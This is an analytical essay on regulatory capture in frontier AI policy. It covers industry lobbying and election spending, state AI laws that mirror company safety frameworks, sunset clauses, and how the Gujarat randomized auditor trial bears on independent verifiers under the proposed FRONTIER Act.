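In AI policy, people who fear a catastrophe might support a licensing rule alongside a large developer that can afford the tests more easily than its rivals. The opposing coalition can be similarly mixed, with defenders of free speech and open research joining companies that want to avoid the cost of testing. Yandle's theory is a reason to look for the commercial interest behind a moral argument, but finding one doesn't show that the argument is wrong. The case for or against Sunday liquor sales was the same whether or not bootleggers profited.

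The legal scholar Fred McChesney added in 1987 that politicians can profit from rules they never pass. A legislator could propose an expensive requirement for AI developers, collect campaign donations from companies that want to stop it, and then let the bill die. McChesney called this rent extraction, where a "rent" is an unusually high profit that a politician can threaten to take away. One of his examples was a federal rule requiring used-car dealers to disclose known defects. Congress vetoed it in 1982, after dealers donated to many members' campaigns.

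Rent extraction is hard to prove, because an insincere threat to legislate looks much like a sincere bill that failed. Companies may also donate to politicians who already agreed with them. Even so, some company money in politics may be closer to a payment for being left alone than an attempt to gain something.

### What would count as evidence of capture

Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. Later researchers have applied it to rules that are too weak as well as to rules that keep out competitors. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues call a policy captured only if it is against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers.

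The political scientist Daniel Carpenter sets a similar but more demanding test. To show capture, a researcher should state what the public interest requires in a form that others can dispute, show that the policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about.

California and New York legislators dropped outside evaluations from their frontier AI bills, a change that suited developers. To show capture, a critic would also need evidence that the evaluations were worth their cost and that lobbying led to their removal. Legislators might have decided for themselves that there were too few competent evaluators. Drafts, emails and meeting records could help distinguish these explanations. It would be especially revealing if a company had told legislators that an evaluation was impossible while carrying out the same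 evaluation for a customer.

People who disagree about the public interest will also disagree about whether a law reflects capture. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation, including innovation, privacy and legal certainty. The same law may look like a sensible compromise to someone who cares most about innovation and like the result of capture to someone worried about catastrophes.

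### What researchers have found about AI companies

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

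| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by deciding which risks officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Influence through academic research and its funding | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of company executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

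Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. Most also feared weak rules, or none at all, more than strict rules that shut out competitors. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

The counts show which channels experts noticed, but they don't measure how much each one changed policy. The list may have prompted some answers, and the interviews took place before any American state had a frontier AI law. But expert interviews can reveal private conduct that documents don't record. One former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details because they know far more about them, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

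*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined whether businesses overwhelm officials with technical evidence, using 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information related to AI. If so, business comments should have cited more sources than other comments. Instead, a business comment of average length cited about four sources, while comparable comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than nine. Businesses relied mostly on websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

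Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture policy through public comments alone, but add that companies have much larger advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. The citation count also doesn't measure how much evidence companies held back, because a developer that describes a secret test result in a private meeting, or never mentions it, adds no citations to the public record.

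In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues describe 27 mechanisms of capture and identify 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common kinds included efforts to shape public debate and disputed interpretations of existing law. They say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs, and their count also depends on what journalists choose to cover. They treat the claim that regulation stifles innovation as a narrative used to justify capture. Companies do use it that way, but the claim may still be true of a particular rule, and checking whether it is requires different evidence.

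### Lobbying and election spending

Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. The number of these lobbyists had more than doubled in a year. According to federal disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million on lobbying in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million, though on many subjects besides AI.

Election spending soon grew much larger. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a network of political committees called Leading the Future, with commitments of more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour light national rules over separate state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to spend tens of millions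 of dollars on state elections.

Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Public First is the main opposition to industry money, though some of its own funding comes from an AI company. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to one of the network's groups in February 2026.

Anthropic may support stricter rules because it sincerely thinks frontier AI is dangerous, because it already follows similar practices and expects the rules to cost its rivals more, or both. A better test of a company's motives would be whether it still supports a rule that costs it more than it costs its competitors.

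The contest also shows that AI companies don't act as one industry. Companies that disagree have a reason to check each other's claims, which can give officials information they would otherwise lack. But this helps little when all the large developers want the same thing, such as keeping their test results from the public.

### Laws that resemble what companies already do

CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. The clearest example is the power to shut down a model completely, which was in California's vetoed SB 1047 but is in none of the later frontier bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. The laws that passed rely heavily on published safety frameworks, which several leading developers had already adopted voluntarily.

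Some evidence fits a theory of regulatory capture. Some experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried that companies' voluntary commitments had in effect set the agenda for regulation. In 2025 Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework for legislators, and that September it endorsed SB 53, saying that it and other frontier developers already followed practices the bill would require. A company gives up little by endorsing a law that requires what it already does, and it may even benefit if the law satisfies public demand for regulation before anyone proposes something stricter.

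There is also an innocent explanation, which is that legislators had no experience of regulating frontier AI and reasonably began with practices that companies had shown were feasible. CSIS describes the result as a "coevolution" of governments and companies, and governments had already shaped some of those practices. For example, companies made the Seoul safety commitments of 2024 at a summit of governments. Writing a voluntary practice into law also makes it enforceable, including against companies that never adopted it or want to abandon it.

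The details partly support each explanation. Of the frameworks CSIS compared, only Anthropic's lacked security measures, so legislators didn't simply copy it. Illinois required outside audits, which went beyond what most developers were doing, but California and New York dropped the same requirement. The strongest evidence of capture would be companies repeatedly removing the duties that would have given the public the most information, without good evidence that those duties were too expensive.

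A company's endorsement of California's SB 813 or AB 1405 would be even weaker evidence that it accepts oversight. SB 813's verification system is voluntary, so a developer can support the law and never hire a verifier. AB 1405 creates a registry for auditors. A company may still have good reasons to support both laws, since it could benefit from a choice of credible auditors, but its later willingness to use them would be stronger evidence.

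### Capture and the burden of proof

A heavy burden of proof on developers can protect established companies from competition, as trucking licences did in Stigler's account. Suppose preparing a safety case costs $30 million a year. A company with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on this, while a startup with $60 million would spend half. The established company could also keep selling its existing models while a new rival waited for clearance.

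For now, the cost of training limits entry more than regulation does. If a training run costs $1 billion, a $30 million safety case adds only 3%. But Ball points out that a fixed threshold will cover more firms, including smaller ones, as today's frontier models become ordinary, so a rule that has little effect on competition this year could have a larger one in three years. Large developers could also influence which tests a regulator requires. For example, a rule requiring a particular kind of testing facility would favor a company that had already built one.

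When the state bears a heavy burden of proof, a developer can win by keeping officials from ever having enough evidence. Companies' control of information came up as an important channel of influence in nine of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. One example was how little OpenAI published about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models.

Officials who need a company's help to understand its models may also adopt its view of which dangers are serious. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who rush to regulate AI may increase this risk, because they have to seek expertise from companies with an interest in the result. Waiting may not help unless the state uses the time to hire its own experts. Even then, it could lose them to the industry, since one interviewee expected companies to compete for the staff who wrote the first AI rules.

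### Who turns up for a renewal vote

An end date can remove a captured rule, but it can also give companies a regular chance to end a useful one. Which is more likely depends on who gains from the rule and how easily they can organise.

Suppose a safety rule costs five developers $1 billion over three years and saves the American public $2 billion. The rule is worth keeping, but each developer loses $200 million while each resident gains about $6. Suppose also that a licensing rule earns the same developers $1 billion by keeping out rivals and costs the public $2 billion. If both rules expire on the same day, the developers will oppose renewing the safety rule and push to renew the licensing rule, while few residents will do much about either.

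The end date puts the useful rule at a further disadvantage, because its poorly organised supporters have to win a new vote to keep it. It helps remove the captured rule only if someone is willing to oppose the developers, and the companies they shut out may be willing. A startup that expected to earn $100 million without the licensing rule would have a much stronger reason to campaign than an ordinary resident.

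This is a version of Coffee's fear that the financial industry would use expiry dates to remove costly safeguards. It also suggests that end dates are most useful on provisions that developers want to keep, such as exemptions, protection from lawsuits and the preemption of state laws, because the best-organised group then has to make the case for renewal. Expensive safety duties are better suited to a review clause, unless legislators think those duties are probably unnecessary.

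McChesney's argument is also a reason to be wary of very short terms. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, renewed it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2015. Each deadline gave companies another reason to lobby and donate. If Congress preempted state AI laws for three years at a time, developers would have a similar reason every three years. Some legislators might prefer repeated renewals to a permanent settlement, even if a longer term would produce better evidence.

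### Auditors chosen by the companies they check

An auditor who depends on a company for work may hesitate to criticise it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in a two-year randomized trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's air and water pollution and sent the results to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, they could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban them for false reports. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800,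 which suggests that many auditors skipped some of the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around two cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee of about $900. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the fund also paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

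Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding auditors who were more honest.

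Pollution also fell at the plants in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Duflo and colleagues measured pollution separately, about six months after the last audit visits, so the result doesn't depend on the auditors' reports.

The trial can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced the parts together. They argue that the parts support each other. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even when someone checks a few readings. Other evidence from the trial suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, but the researchers didn't randomize that part separately.

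### What would transfer to frontier AI

Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act both let developers choose and pay the organisations that check them, as Gujarat's old system did. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. The incentives are similar enough to be worrying, but the similarity is not evidence that AI auditors are already writing false reports.

Repeated measurement is the hardest part to copy, because two AI experts may disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate, while two engineers can measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. For narrower questions, repetition could work better with AI than with factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a second team could run the same test on a stored copy of the same model. It could also check whether a developer had completed every test it promised.

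Because there are so few frontier AI developers, checking 20% of reports at random would often miss a verifier entirely. In Gujarat, an audit team with 15 plants had about a 96% chance that the engineers would check at least one of them, assuming an independent 20% chance for each. At the same rate, a verifier that wrote two reports a year about one AI developer would have only a 36% chance of being checked. With five very large developers and two reports a year on each, it would make sense to check all ten reports.

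More honest reports would also need to have consequences. Gujarat's regulator could fine a plant or cut off its electricity. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a developer can keep a model on the market after its verifier finds a serious fault, unless the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order. A truthful verifier might record the danger better without reducing it much.

### Making auditors more independent

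The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on licensing. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a new Commerce Department official who would license and oversee verifiers. The bill would also ban material misrepresentations in their reports. Losing a licence would be a serious penalty for a verifier, but the threat would deter false reports only if someone were likely to discover them. Gujarat's regulator could also ban auditors, and false reports were still common there.

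The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on verifiers' independence from the AI industry. The office could find out, for example, whether one verifier earned 80% of its income from a single developer. But Congress could ignore the report, and the office couldn't make a developer change its verifier.

If verifiers were assigned at random and paid from a shared fund, they would earn the same amount whatever they found, and a lenient report wouldn't help them win the next assignment. Suppose each of the ten yearly reports costs $5 million and a second team's check of it costs $2 million, for a total of $70 million. If five developers with at least $5 billion each in revenue split this equally, each would pay $14 million, or less than 0.3% of its revenue.

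A random draw to assign verifiers to developers would have to exclude those with conflicts of interest, such as recent consulting work for the developer. Each verifier would also need to stay long enough to learn a company's systems, perhaps two years. If only two or three organisations were qualified, the draw would provide less protection, because developers could court all of them at once. Individual auditors might also hope for a job at a developer, so the rules would need to make them wait before accepting one.

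Developers could also lobby whoever ran the fund. Under that pressure, an agency might set the fee so low that verifiers skipped difficult tests, as many auditors in Gujarat apparently did. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for AI research and better access to policymaking for civil society groups. These measures would help people outside the industry judge whether the fee covered a proper audit.

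Legislators could also make verifiers' licences expire every two years. Gujarat's auditor certificates already expired that often, but renewal didn't depend on how accurate an auditor's past readings had been. With a second team checking every report, the licensing official could compare each verifier's findings with the repeated tests and refuse to renew the licence of any verifier that kept missing faults.
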